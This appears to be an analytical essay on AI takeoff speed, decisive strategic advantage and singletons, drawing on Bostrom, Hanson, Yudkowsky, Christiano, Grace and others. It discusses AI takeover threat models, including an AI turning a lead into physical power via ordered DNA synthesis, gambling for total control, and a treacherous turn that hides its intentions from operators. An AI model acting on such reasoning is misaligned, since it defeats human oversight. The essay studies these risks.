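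The shape of the curve depends on how these two quantities change. Write I for intelligence, I₀ for its starting level, t for time and r for a constant. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays fixed, then

dI/dt = rI, which gives I = I₀e^(rt).

This is exponential growth, with a doubling time of about 0.69/r. Now suppose that recalcitrance also halves whenever intelligence doubles. Then

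dI/dt = rI².

Dividing by I² and integrating gives 1/I₀ − 1/I = rt, and rearranging gives

I = I₀/(1 − rI₀t).

The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(rI₀), and before that moment intelligence passes every finite level. The two curves start out looking alike. With I₀ = 1 and r = 0.1 per year, they compare as follows:

| Years elapsed | Exponential path | Diverging path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
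| 5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.7 | no finite value |

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a diverging path, on which each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the one before. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI researchers running on them take over the work of improving them. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year because the researchers now run twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into four years.

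This model may describe growth well until some limit intervenes, so using it doesn't require believing in infinite intelligence. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that the divergence depends on an unstated assumption that improvement is continuous. In practice, an AI takes time to build a successor, which then builds another. If each round adds the square of the current level, a system that starts at 1 goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. This is far faster than exponential growth, but if every round takes six months, the level is still finite on any given date. Growth diverges in finite time only if the length of each round shrinks towards zero quickly enough, as in Solomonoff's model. Training a model or manufacturing a chip probably takes some minimum time, so divergence is harder to reach than the equation suggests.

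Grace set out Bostrom's argument for a fast takeoff in ten steps and did not think it held. Grace thought the most controversial step was the claim that rapid progress before the crossover would either become explosive by itself or soon lead to the crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster. If its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement comes only 1.0005 times as fast. Google would have to supply most of what its employees use before its own products noticeably sped up its work.

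Grace also used renewable energy to test whether money and attention speed up a technology's progress. Public funding in rich countries rose steeply around 1980, after an oil crisis, but the measures of technical progress that Grace found hardly responded. Grace chose the example before seeing the results, though one technology can't settle the question.

One participant in the reading group asked why a machine able to read the whole internet would not have read most of it before reaching human level, and why its builders would not already have bought cheap hardware. Another replied that weaker systems might be unable to use these resources at all, but conceded that the sudden change in ability would then need explaining.

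### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose that two projects follow the same exponential path and one of them started six months earlier. If ability doubles every d years, the leader has I₀ × 2^(t/d) and the follower has I₀ × 2^((t − 0.5)/d). Dividing the first expression by the second cancels both I₀ and t:

leader's advantage = 2^(lead / doubling time)

| Doubling time | Advantage from a six-month lead |
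|---|---|
| 15 years | 1.02 times |
| 1 year | 1.4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |
| 1 week | 67 million times |

When Hanson and Bostrom were writing, the world economy doubled about every fifteen years. If an AI project's ability grew at that pace, a six-month lead would put it about 2% ahead of its rival. If ability doubled every week, the same lead would be overwhelming, even if the rival followed exactly the same path six months later.

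The formula also shows how fast ability would have to grow to produce the 10,000-fold rise in productivity that Christiano thought a billion-dollar team would need. Suppose everyone else works with methods six months behind the team's. Since 10,000 is about 2^13.3, ability would have to double 13.3 times in those six months, or about once every two weeks. Doubling every month would be extraordinary by any historical standard, but it would only give the team the output of a 64-billion-dollar project, a tiny part of the world economy.

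On an exponential path the leader's relative advantage never changes. On the diverging path it grows without limit:

leader's advantage = 1 + lead / time left before the leader's curve diverges

With a six-month lead, the leader is 1.5 times as capable as the follower one year before the divergence, 7 times as capable one month before, and more than 180 times as capable one day before. The ratio reaches 10,000 about 26 minutes before the divergence. With a lead of just one day, the ratio would also reach 10,000, about nine seconds before the divergence.

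Those minutes aren't a literal prediction, because the model will have broken down by then. But the leader's advantage can grow very fast even without divergence. If each round in the round-by-round example takes six months and one project is a round ahead, its advantage goes from 2 to 3, then to 7, 43 and 1,807. A modest lead can therefore become enormous if growth stays well above exponential for long enough. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mentions this widening gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind as one of the dangers of recursive self-improvement.

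All these figures assume that the follower learns nothing from the leader. Hanson thought this was where the argument went wrong.

### Can one project outgrow the world?

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects blog posts, mostly from late 2008, in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argue about whether one system would win a fast takeoff. Hanson begins with an imaginary company, UberTool, which asks investors to fund a set of tools useful for improving one another. The company plans to keep its main improvements secret until it can suddenly dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

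The closest real example Hanson knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. Engelbart's team invented the mouse and a working hypertext system, and demonstrated its work to a thousand computer professionals in 1968. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software in advance would have helped it much. Effective tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

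Yudkowsky replied that the important difference was recursion, meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. He thought this largely explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson did not see why AIs would have a greater cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools.

Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. The gap grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices or if one success makes the next easier. It shrinks if information leaks, if competitors share standards or if they need supplies from one another. Early in the history of life, one form seems to have eliminated all others on Earth. The farming and industrial revolutions were much less lopsided, which Hanson attributed mainly to information becoming harder to contain.

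A few choices might matter a great deal in AI if a new overall design, or "architecture", made a system much better at everything. In a passage that Grace quotes, Hanson reported that in nine years as an AI researcher he had never seen one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another, and that getting many details right mattered more.

Hanson reviewed Bostrom's book in 2014 and, as *Superintelligence 6* notes, again doubted that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world. He saw intelligence as skill averaged over many mental tasks, so a system good at all of them would need thousands of well-made software modules. A small project would have to improve these faster than everyone else combined, even though others were already trying and would also benefit from better tools. Secrecy would stop others from copying the project's inventions, but it would also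 deprive the project of income. He accepted, though, that computer emulations of human brains could bring a sudden gain, because an emulation that almost works is not very useful.

Grace's notes include a simple model that supports Hanson's point about scale. In the model, a project starts out a tenth as large as the world. It reaches the crossover, where its own work begins to drive most of its improvement, only once it has grown as large as the world. Grace observed that until then, most of its progress comes from everyone else, which suggests that everyone else is improving at a similar pace.

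Yudkowsky agreed that shared knowledge keeps leads small. China's economy, for example, was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by 3%, because China could cheaply import knowledge that others had already produced. But chimpanzees could not import human genes, so our ancestors kept moving further ahead of them.

AI projects would resemble the chimpanzee case if only a few were in the lead, they published little, and their programs were too different for them to exchange improvements. The leader's AI might then make a large jump in ability late in its development, and a rival seven days behind would suddenly face an AI capable of shutting it down. The projects would resemble countries if there were many of them and their AIs were similar enough for them to trade code. Yudkowsky leaned towards the first case, mostly because he expected high returns on reinvestment. He gave less weight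 to the incompatibility of AI designs at the time, and he respected Hanson's reasons for thinking it might not last.

High returns also weaken the argument that a project needs to sell its inventions. In Yudkowsky's deliberately extreme example, a discovery lets its owner take over the universe within five seconds. The owner would gain more by keeping quiet for those five seconds than by selling the discovery for a billion dollars. Yudkowsky did not consider that speed plausible. But a project gives up much less by staying secret for a few days than for several years, so Hanson's objection is weaker the faster the takeoff.

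### Selling the technology and controlling the copies

Christiano, who made a fuller case for slow takeoff in a 2018 essay, raised a related objection in the text Grace published in 2014. New technologies usually spread around the world, or in wartime at least throughout a country or coalition. A small group with a better method still does research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless the method is good enough to make up for the group's size. The group would normally sell or lease its technology, since a technology is more useful the more widely people apply it. War makes sharing riskier, but Christiano expected alliances to share until at most a handful of competing factions remained. Anyone who expects AI to give one group a decisive advantage therefore has to explain why AI is an unusual technology.

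One reader answered that conquest might require much less than half the world's output, because controlling the armies of the northern hemisphere could be enough, and that an AI could steal resources instead of producing them. Christiano replied that even a 1,000-fold rise in productivity would leave the project smaller than the world's militaries, and that a rich firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to rob everyone else without serious consequences. Daniel Kokotajlo, who has also argued that a soft takeoff could produce a decisive advantage, suggested in a later comment that an AI might not have to fight the world, because it could advise one side in a war between humans and end up in charge afterward.

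Christiano did see one way for a small company to become dominant. If AI research suddenly turned out to be far more valuable than anything else, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. That would require an abrupt change that investors had not anticipated, which he thought fairly unlikely. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Much of their disagreement was therefore about speed, and evidence for a slower or more predictable takeoff would also be evidence against a single winner.

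Rivals might also copy the leader. Bostrom thought that even a team watching a competitor closely could need months to change its approach. One reader asked why a team with such good access couldn't just run the leader's code. Another suggested that the team might be slow to accept that its own technology had lost, or that the code might depend on different hardware. These delays seem realistic, but whether they are long enough to preserve the lead again depends on the doubling time.

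Grace's point about copies under different owners applies even if one company's AI is far ahead. The company might sell versions to many organisations and adapt each to its buyer's goals, so the copies would not act as one strategic unit. Grace thought new technologies usually spread this way. For example, a lone inventor of writing could reasonably have seen it as a route to power, but probably should not have kept it secret.

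Yudkowsky's discussion of whether large minds must split into rival parts suggests a partial reply to Grace's objection. Humans have conflicting selfish interests because of how they evolved, while insects in a colony share a genetic fate and seem to cooperate without comparable difficulty. Copies of an AI might also share a goal, whoever owned them. The objection holds if buyers can determine what their copies want, but dividing up ownership offers much less protection if every copy keeps the same underlying goal.

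Yudkowsky did not think a takeoff shared among many AIs would be safe for people either. The AIs could trade improvements with one another but could not easily install them in human brains. Unless some AIs cared about people for their own sake, humans would be like a poor country that had cut itself off from foreign investment.

### Why the winner might take control

Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use a decisive strategic advantage to form a singleton, partly because of how each would treat risk. Grace's reading group discussed the United States in 1945, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. One member thought it could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities and building more bombs before the Soviet Union recovered. A sceptic pointed out that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry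 in 1941 and 1942. Another member, drawing on Bostrom's point about risk, argued that the American government would probably have refused a gamble with a 50% chance each of supremacy and destruction, while an AI with different values might have accepted it.

The difference comes from how much each additional gain is worth. A person with a comfortable life gains little from becoming a thousand times richer and has a lot to lose. An AI that values every unit of resources equally and controls 1% of them would accept a coin toss between having everything and having nothing, because the toss would give it 50% on average.

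People who seize power also have to worry about their own supporters, while a group of AI copies with one goal would have less reason to fear a coup. Bostrom included AI solutions to problems of loyalty among the factors that could widen a project's lead. An AI could also want control for unselfish reasons. One reader noted that an AI that only wanted to prevent murder or torture would find this much easier with ultimate power.

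Yudkowsky (2008) had earlier concluded from this line of thought, in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, that the future of intelligent life from Earth depends mainly on whichever mind first crosses some key threshold, such as the point where self-improvement sustains itself. He called this the first-mover effect. His example was again *Homo sapiens*, which got slightly ahead of its relatives and ended up with all the technology.

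Yudkowsky also described how an AI might turn a lead in intelligence into physical power. It would work out how proteins fold, email DNA sequences to laboratories that make molecules to order, and use the results to build microscopic factories. He imagined this taking about a week. DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised program that does not improve itself, has since largely solved the prediction of protein structures. That step therefore did not require a superintelligence, and the later steps remain speculative.

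If the first mover determines the outcome, one group has to build a safe AI on its first attempt, before anyone builds an unsafe one. Laws and professional norms that make most AIs safe would not be enough, because a single exception could cause a global catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in intelligence were more likely than not, though he would not give precise odds.

He also argued that people should prepare for such jumps even if they were unsure one would come. Plans made for slow-growing AIs would fail catastrophically if a first mover appeared. If no jump came, the technical work on building one safe AI would still help people make most AIs safe. This argument is reasonable if AIs with bad goals are the main danger whether takeoff is fast or slow, but it is much weaker if the danger in a slow takeoff is that people gradually hand over control to systems that do exactly what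 their owners ask.

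## How these expectations pushed gradual routes aside, and what else may explain the neglect

A researcher who expected a fast takeoff with one winner could take every gradual danger seriously and still leave all of them off a list of AI catastrophes. In that scenario, slow harms would have no time to build up, AIs would have no rivals to compete with, and the whole future would depend on one system's goals. The winner might also stop gradual decline, so that danger would look temporary.

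### No time, no rivals and one set of goals

Suppose people hand all their decisions to AI over forty years, at an even pace of 2.5% a year. They would hand over 25% during a ten-year takeoff, 2.5% during a one-year takeoff and about 0.02% during a three-day takeoff. In the three-day case, a superintelligence would arrive before anyone noticed the handover.

The Bayesian Investor blog's 2014 *Book review* of *Superintelligence* applied this reasoning to the risk that competition among brain emulations would drive out human traits. If emulations and AGI arrived close enough together for people to influence which came first, the reviewer didn't expect the gap between them to be long enough for competition to have large effects.

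Even if takeoff is fast, harm from weaker systems could build up for decades beforehand, because takeoff in Bostrom's sense starts only when a machine reaches roughly human level. Kasirzadeh's story of fabricated media, lost jobs and hijacked household devices does not require human-level AI. Anyone who dismisses these earlier harms because takeoff will be fast must also assume that weaker AI changes little, or that the damage will stop mattering once a superintelligence takes charge.

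A single winner would also end the competition behind the handover story, in which companies and armies give up control because their rivals do. Without rivals, the winner would face no competitive pressure to trade safety or human control for an advantage. Competition before the takeoff would remain, and might get worse, since coming second would mean losing everything. But the danger then is that a hurried project builds a badly designed AI, a failure already included in lists of how one system can go wrong.

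Bostrom's 2005 note on singletons helps explain why the goals of a single winning system would matter so much. Bostrom points out that if one country adopts ruinous policies today, other countries may overtake it, invade it or serve as a model for reform, and some of its people can emigrate. A bad singleton would have no outside world to provide these protections, and good enough surveillance might let it last forever. Anyone who expects such a system will care most about what it will value, and will describe the ways its goals could go wrong in much more detail than anything else.

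This focus on goals fits the early catalogues better than the other two effects do. Expecting little time and no rivals would have led authors to omit gradual routes, but most of the catalogues include one. Authors who focused almost entirely on one system's goals could still mention a gradual route in a paragraph, and several did.

### The singleton as a cure

Bostrom wrote about gradual decline years before any of these catalogues appeared. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he described futures in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent beings but gradually eliminates everything people value about them. Play, art and perhaps consciousness use up resources. If beings without them multiply faster, those beings will eventually make up nearly the whole population, even though nobody wants this and no single year brings a disaster.

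A small difference in growth rates is enough for one group to displace another. Suppose 99% of a population spend part of their income on music, friends and rest, and their numbers grow by 9% a year, while the other 1% spend everything on expansion and grow by 10%. The two groups will be equal in size after about 500 years, and after another 500 the first group will be down to 1% of the population.

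Now suppose a world authority taxes expansion until both groups grow by 9%, so that their shares stop changing. Bostrom calls this kind of intervention reshaping the fitness function, or changing which traits help their owners multiply. A single country could not do it alone, because untaxed populations elsewhere would outgrow its own. Bostrom therefore argued that, under certain conditions, only a globally coordinated policy could prevent the decline, and a singleton could carry one out. One member of Grace's reading group went further, saying that the singleton concept was originally meant to halt these selection pressures. On this view, even a very limited singleton would be enough if it could stop the most efficient competitors from displacing everyone else.

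Bostrom expected a singleton to form eventually, partly because people have organised themselves into ever larger units, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states. He took this trend to point towards a single order for the whole world. If evolution takes centuries to cause damage and a singleton forms within one century, the danger is only temporary.

Other writers also saw a singleton as an answer to competition. Yudkowsky argued in a November 2008 post, as *Seq Rerun Singletons Rule OK* summarises it, that people could create a singleton that does nothing nasty. He argued that this might be better than a world in which many agents fight over resources and can protect themselves only through constant defence and deterrence. The blogger Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch* describes competition slowly eroding human values, and Alexander hoped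 that a superintelligence with human values would take charge and end that competition.

None of this proves that anyone left slow problems off a list because they expected a singleton to solve them. In the 2005 note, Bostrom treats gradual decline as a reason to want a good singleton, but he also warns that a singleton could turn out bad. Still, the effect may have been similar, because people who thought that one safe superintelligence would also end arms races and evolutionary decline had good reason to work on making it safe and leave the slower problems to it.

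### Which of Bostrom's conclusions need a jump

Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, worked out how much of the case in *Superintelligence* depends on a discontinuity. The book combines a focus on the alignment problem, which is the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend, with an assumption that superintelligence will probably arrive through a jump in one system's capabilities. From these, Bostrom concludes that existential catastrophe is a likely outcome. Adamczewski found that three steps on the way to this conclusion depend on the jump:

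- **One AI gains a decisive strategic advantage.** It has to be far more powerful than every other AI in existence. If progress is gradual, other projects should have systems that are nearly as good.
- **Trial and error can't solve the alignment problem.** With gradual progress, developers could find mistakes in weaker systems and correct them before building stronger ones.
- **The AI makes a "treacherous turn".** It behaves well while it is weak, then turns on people once it is strong enough to win. With gradual progress, less capable systems would presumably try to hide their goals and fail, which would give people a warning.

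This analysis explains why the early case was so closely tied to one decisive system, but it somewhat overstates the importance of a jump. If growth is fast enough, a six-month lead becomes overwhelming even if progress is smooth. Smooth progress that took only a few days would also leave developers little time to learn from weaker systems. The first two steps therefore need either a jump or very fast growth. The third probably does too, because a warning an hour before the takeover would be of little use.

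A decisive advantage depends on the gap between the strongest AI and the next strongest. Without a jump or very fast growth, the gap between AIs and humans becomes important. One commenter on Adamczewski's summary pointed out that people can also lose influence over the future because of this second gap. It can become just as wide when a thousand AIs advance side by side, so a list based only on one AI's lead over the others will leave it out.

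The same commenter responded to the obvious objection that people would correct badly aligned systems early, while they were still weak. The commenter argued that a visible flaw may still be hard to fix, and that people may keep using a system because it is "aligned enough" to be useful. Another commenter imagined decades of worsening accidents, ending in one too big to survive. During those decades, some countries ban research while others speed it up because they believe smarter systems will help with alignment. This commenter was confident that a 200-year takeoff would be slow enough to avoid this outcome, but less confident the faster the takeoff.

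Adamczewski analyzed what the arguments depend on, which may differ from what led people to make them. He noted that it was often unclear which argument motivated a given researcher, and asked researchers to say which one did.

### What the doubters wrote

If the expectation of a fast takeoff pushed gradual routes aside, people who doubted a fast takeoff should have written more about those routes. Brian Tomasik, a researcher mainly concerned with preventing suffering, fits this prediction best. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), Tomasik recalls that he long leaned towards Yudkowsky's view because he respected Yudkowsky's opinions, and that he hadn't examined the details closely. In early 2014, a friend argued that limited computing power would make AI progress slow and let it spread through society. Tomasik came to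 expect a soft takeoff, in which many parts of society change together.

A short section of the essay describes how AI could slowly escape human control. Tomasik compares the world economy to a superintelligence that already exists. The economy uses its tools and knowledge to make better ones, and it pushes towards more output whether or not any individual wants that. Machines might first become useful trading partners, then put people out of business, then gain political influence and finally control the world. Tomasik compares this to an invasive species displacing a native one, and to Internet Explorer displacing Netscape.

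This is the closest example to a before-and-after comparison, since Tomasik changed his mind about takeoff and then described a gradual route. But it involves only one person, and the section is only a few paragraphs of a very long essay. Tomasik also still thought a singleton plausible in the long run, because a computer can reprogram its servants to want to obey, whereas a human king can lose power to rebellious ones. Competition could therefore end in a singleton and would probably not return.

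The Bayesian Investor review also fits the prediction. The reviewer thought a winner-take-all outcome less likely than Bostrom did, and gave takeoff speed as almost the only reason. The reviewer also asks writers to pay more attention to whether several AGIs would merge into a singleton, how they would treat lesser intelligences, and what people could offer unfriendly AGIs in return for a habitable place to live.

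Long before his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson had built a model that predicts a wasteful race to colonise space unless a singleton prevents it, and he later wrote at length about competition among brain emulations. Both are gradual outcomes with many actors, but he was much less inclined than Bostrom to regard such outcomes as catastrophes. In *Earth a Status Report*, written after a request to comment on Alexander's essay, Hanson calls competition at the largest scales our only robust solution so far to "system rot", and warns that global governance might rot as well.

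Part of the difference may come from values. One reader of Yudkowsky's *Singletons Rule OK* thought that Hanson cared more about total well-being and Yudkowsky more about the average. Someone who values the total may prefer a competitive future if it supports far more lives, even if each life is worse. This disagreement doesn't depend on takeoff speed, so two people could expect the same slow transition and only one of them consider it a failure.

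Christiano doubted that one project would win, but in 2014 he was also less worried than Bostrom about slow evolutionary decline. A member of Grace's reading group proposed a singleton that would only restrain evolution. Christiano disagreed completely with the proposal's picture of the future and thought such a singleton would not be very important. A commenter called Paul, very probably Christiano, guessed in a comment on the Bayesian Investor review that emulations could avoid harmful value drift without a huge loss of productivity.

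Christiano did worry about one slow danger, misaligned AI. According to Adamczewski, he and Grace argued that if AIs spread through the economy before anyone solves the alignment problem, human values will eventually lose their influence. They seemed undecided about whether to call this an existential risk. Their doubts about a jump changed their view of how humans might lose control, but they still regarded misaligned goals as the cause.

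Bostrom is the main counterexample. Despite his views on takeoff and singletons, he wrote the 2004 paper on evolution and a chapter on a world without a single winner. Sotala listed sudden and gradual routes side by side. Expecting one winner did not stop people from thinking about gradual dangers. It may have affected where they discussed them, since Bostrom covered them in a separate paper and a separate chapter, while the central argument of *Superintelligence* is about one system.

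### Planning for an unlikely takeoff

People can also focus on fast takeoff without thinking it likely. Tomasik reports an argument by Cotton-Barratt and Ord that work on hard takeoffs may be more valuable even if soft ones are more probable. In a hard takeoff, society would have less warning and fewer people would have worked on the problem, so each person's work would matter more.

Simple arithmetic shows how far this argument can go. Let p be the probability of a hard takeoff, and suppose that an hour spent preparing for one does k times as much good, if it happens, as an hour spent preparing for a soft takeoff does if that happens. Preparing for the hard takeoff is better in expectation when

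p × k > 1 − p, or k > (1 − p)/p.

If a hard takeoff has a 20% chance, an hour of work on it is the better choice only when it would be more than 4 times as useful in a hard takeoff as an hour of work on a soft takeoff would be in a soft one. The threshold rises to 9 times at a 10% chance and 99 times at 1%. Someone who thinks a soft takeoff is nine times as likely could therefore reasonably spend a career on the hard one, if they expect that work to be more than 9 times as useful.

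Bostrom used similar reasoning in *Superintelligence*, in passages that Tomasik quotes. He expected most preparations for a slow takeoff to become obsolete, because better solutions would become visible as the takeoff went on. He also thought individuals might have more influence if governments were late to notice AI, so activists might want to plan mainly for that case "even if they believe" that early government control is more likely.

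Tomasik had several objections. A hard takeoff might be too improbable for its extra leverage to compensate. Studying the most likely future also teaches people more that is useful for other problems, such as international relations, than studying an improbable scenario does. And early work can matter in a slow takeoff, because early ideas persist. Images from the *Terminator* films still affect how journalists write about AI. Some technical results also last, such as proofs of how much computation a problem requires.

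Tomasik's broader point was that people should improve their probabilities before calculating payoffs in detail. Medieval philosophers would have achieved more by asking whether God existed than by working out which acts of worship had the greatest expected benefit. If researchers study mainly the scenario with the highest leverage, they may never find out that their whole set of scenarios is wrong. Tomasik suggested concentrating on the case where AI takes over within a few years of reaching human level.

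The argument from leverage partly competes with the main explanation. One reader of Adamczewski's summary had the impression that many people who worked on AI because of a possible discontinuity put its probability below 50%, and perhaps well below. Those people did not expect a fast takeoff, but they still had to think one possible and unusually dangerous, so the two explanations overlap. They differ in how priorities should respond when opinion changes. If people listed fast-takeoff routes because they thought a fast takeoff likely, new evidence for slow progress should change the lists fairly soon. If they listed them because of leverage, a person with k = 20 could lower p from 50% to 10% and keep the same priorities, since the threshold is just under 5%.

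Part of the same argument is that work matters more when other people neglect it. Tomasik thought society would "pick up the slack" as AI became more prominent, which made early work on a slow transition less valuable. In a takeoff of three days, by contrast, nobody else would have time to start. A small group might therefore leave unemployment or regulation to economists and governments, even while taking both seriously.

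### Too mild, or too hard to influence?

Some writers may have left out gradual harms because they thought them too mild. The Bayesian Investor reviewer considered that many people might lack the resources to survive among emulations, and called this scary but less bad than extinction, which would also prevent an enormous number of future lives. Adamczewski examined misuse of AI, war between great powers and the erosion of values through competition. None of these risks crucially depends on a jump, but he thought they were rarely existential in scale.

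This explanation competes with the one based on takeoff. Someone who expects a fifty-year takeoff can leave job losses off a list of existential risks for the same reason as someone who expects a three-day one. The explanation accounts for the omission of unemployment much better than for the omission of a permanent loss of control, which would be existential under most definitions.

Expectations about a single winner may still have influenced judgments of severity. Damage in a world of many states looks recoverable, unlike damage by a singleton, because of the protections Bostrom described. But those protections only work when the failure is local. They fail if every country hands control to AI under the same competitive pressure, because there is no healthy country left to imitate or flee to.

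There is less evidence that people avoided gradual routes because those routes were hard to influence. The same reviewer had the impression that Bostrom doubted people could do much about a world with several superhuman AGIs. The reviewer found this strange, since giving AIs good values seems almost as useful in that world as in a world with one. Paul replied that he thought most of the problems in the book remained relevant with many AGIs, and that Bostrom probably thought so too.

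Expectations about takeoff could still have affected what seemed practical. Tomasik noted that if a few developers of the first self-improving AI will determine the outcome, altruists should try to influence those developers or their superiors. If society as a whole shapes AI, political institutions and non-technical thinkers matter much more. A few dozen researchers in 2008 could more realistically hope to persuade one project than to reform the world economy. This account fits well with the main explanation, because the expectation of one winner made the problem look small enough to work on.

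### Habits of thought and simpler stories

The field's founders may also have been drawn to problems in designing a single agent. One of their concerns was whether an AI that rewrites itself would keep its values and could trust its modified self. A commenter on Adamczewski's summary noted that this question has nothing to do with sudden growth. Someone fascinated by it could work on it for years and produce a list of single-system failures without holding any firm view about takeoff.

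The most relevant evidence comes from the researcher Andrew Critch, who had repeatedly argued for more attention to situations with many AIs and many people in charge of them. In *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot*, Critch reports that readers of LessWrong, the forum where much of the early discussion took place, were much harder to convince than conscientious AI researchers outside that community. This is one person's experience, and it doesn't show whether the difference came from training or from belief in a fast takeoff, because LessWrong readers had also read far more arguments for one. Yampolskiy's matrix is better evidence for a habit of looking inside one system, since it did not depend on a takeoff.

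Some of the neglect may depend on who is counted as part of the field. The commenter on Adamczewski's summary who mentioned self-modification also observed that some people in 2010 surely thought misuse was the main risk from AI. When their arguments became prominent later, these people may have already held their views and only recently been counted as part of the field. If so, anyone who bases a history on a few catalogues will wrongly conclude that people in the field changed their minds, when the field had actually come to include different people.

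Authors might also have favoured stories about one system because they are easier to write. With thousands of AIs, an author has to predict how they, their owners and several governments will react to one another, which is harder than guessing one AI's goals and working out what follows. This explanation is compatible with the main one, and it fits the finding that gradual routes were present but undeveloped. But the difficulty depends on the author's tools. Hanson used ordinary economics to analyse a competitive world in great detail, and Bostrom did something similar in his chapter on wages and capital.

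If convenience mattered much, arguments for gradual routes should have stayed sketchy even after people stopped relying on a jump. Adamczewski found that by 2019 the newer arguments had become prominent but were generally less detailed than the older ones. This may also be because they were only a few years old, and Bostrom had needed a whole book to set out the older case.

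## Why many researchers came to expect continuous takeoff

In 2018 most of the detailed writing on takeoff still favoured a jump, and many people in AI safety strongly disagreed with anyone who doubted one. Christiano (2018), the most influential doubter, wrote in *Takeoff speeds* that the two sides disagreed about what the world would look like in the years before superintelligence. He expected somewhat weaker AI to have transformed it already. The other side, as he understood it, pictured a world much like that of 2018 in which somebody was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

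### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano's argument has four steps:

1. For almost any technology, it is easier to build a slightly worse version than the full one.
2. If many people are trying, someone will therefore finish the worse version first.
3. An AI slightly worse than a superintelligence would still bring almost as much economic growth and almost as much military power.
4. So the world will already have changed radically by the time the first superintelligence appears.

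Suppose a company could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, a competitor could have raised half as much, trained an AI that merely transformed the economy, and collected six months of enormous profits. Another group could have bought a large military advantage sooner and more cheaply, and used it to seize the company's assets. Christiano thought that even an AI at a stage comparable to a chimpanzee's, if designed to be useful, would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive advantage in 2018, but that by the time anyone could build one, rivals would have something nearly as good.

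He answered most arguments for a sudden takeoff by saying that a less capable or less practical AI would come first. An AI that is mediocre at improving itself would come before one that is very good at it, and an AI that takes companies a moderate time to introduce would come before one they can put to work at once. He named nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception to this pattern.

Christiano turned this into a forecast that world output will complete a doubling over four years before it first doubles in one year. Suppose annual growth is 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 40% and then 100%. Output multiplies by about 2.4 in the four years before the last one, so this counts as a slow takeoff, even though the economy goes from ordinary growth to doubling in a year within six years. If growth goes straight from 3% to 3,000%, the takeoff is fast.

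Christiano is known for expecting a continuous takeoff, but he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Christiano thought the best argument for a jump came from human evolution. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* says that humans descend from ape-like ancestors no more capable than chimpanzees, and that in a geologically short time they developed language, art and science and came to dominate the world. The argument is that if a modest change to the brain could cause this, AI might make a similar jump in capability after a modest change to its program.

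Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for scientific ability. It selects for whatever helps an animal reproduce now, so the fact that chimpanzees are useless as scientists is little evidence of how hard it is to build a moderately useful mind. AI designers, by contrast, will aim for usefulness at every stage. He thinks progress is usually smooth on whatever people are trying to improve, but can be very uneven on everything else.

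*Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* turns this reply into a thought experiment. If something had bred animals specifically to reach civilisation, would their progress have been much more continuous than ours? Christiano would say yes, while the person who posed it leaned slightly towards no. Another participant thought simple changes with large effects probably did exist for apes, and that the real issue was whether AI designers would fail to find the equivalent changes early. A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* also thought simple changes would favour a fast takeoff. If only complicated changes produce a jump, there is less reason to expect anyone to find them.

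The comparison may also overstate the role of individual brains. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* suggests that humans may owe their success to groups that pool knowledge through language. If so, the great leap came from sharing knowledge, and a program trained on human writing already starts with much of that knowledge.

In September 2021, Yudkowsky answered Christiano's point about evolution. He argued that natural selection makes few genetic changes at a time, yet humans gained a huge range of abilities that chimpanzees lack. To him, this showed that some designs gain very general ability from a small addition, whatever evolution was selecting for. He thought an AI project could find such a design by chance too.

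This is good evidence that such designs exist, but it doesn't show that AI developers will reach one before weaker systems have changed the economy. Christiano's reply also has a gap, because developers can aim for usefulness at every stage and still find that the most useful design is only a small change away from a much less useful one.

### Can a near miss have almost no effect?

Yudkowsky's main objection was to step 3. He agreed that every powerful AI will have precursors, but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the impact. He argued that no earlier company had both nearly all of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its market value, and that no earlier cryptocurrency had both nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

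Feedback can turn a small difference in design into a large difference in results. In Yudkowsky's reactor example, two almost identical designs can have a neutron multiplication factor (k) of 0.999, at which the chain reaction dies out, or 1.001, at which it grows. By the same reasoning, a mediocre self-improving AI might appear only a month, or an hour, before an excellent one.

Smooth progress could also end in a treacherous turn. An AI has good reason to wait if it can hide only 95% of its intentions from its operators, and reason to act if it can hide all of them. The operators may see the earlier, clumsier AI avoid behaviour they dislike and take this as a sign that their training is working.

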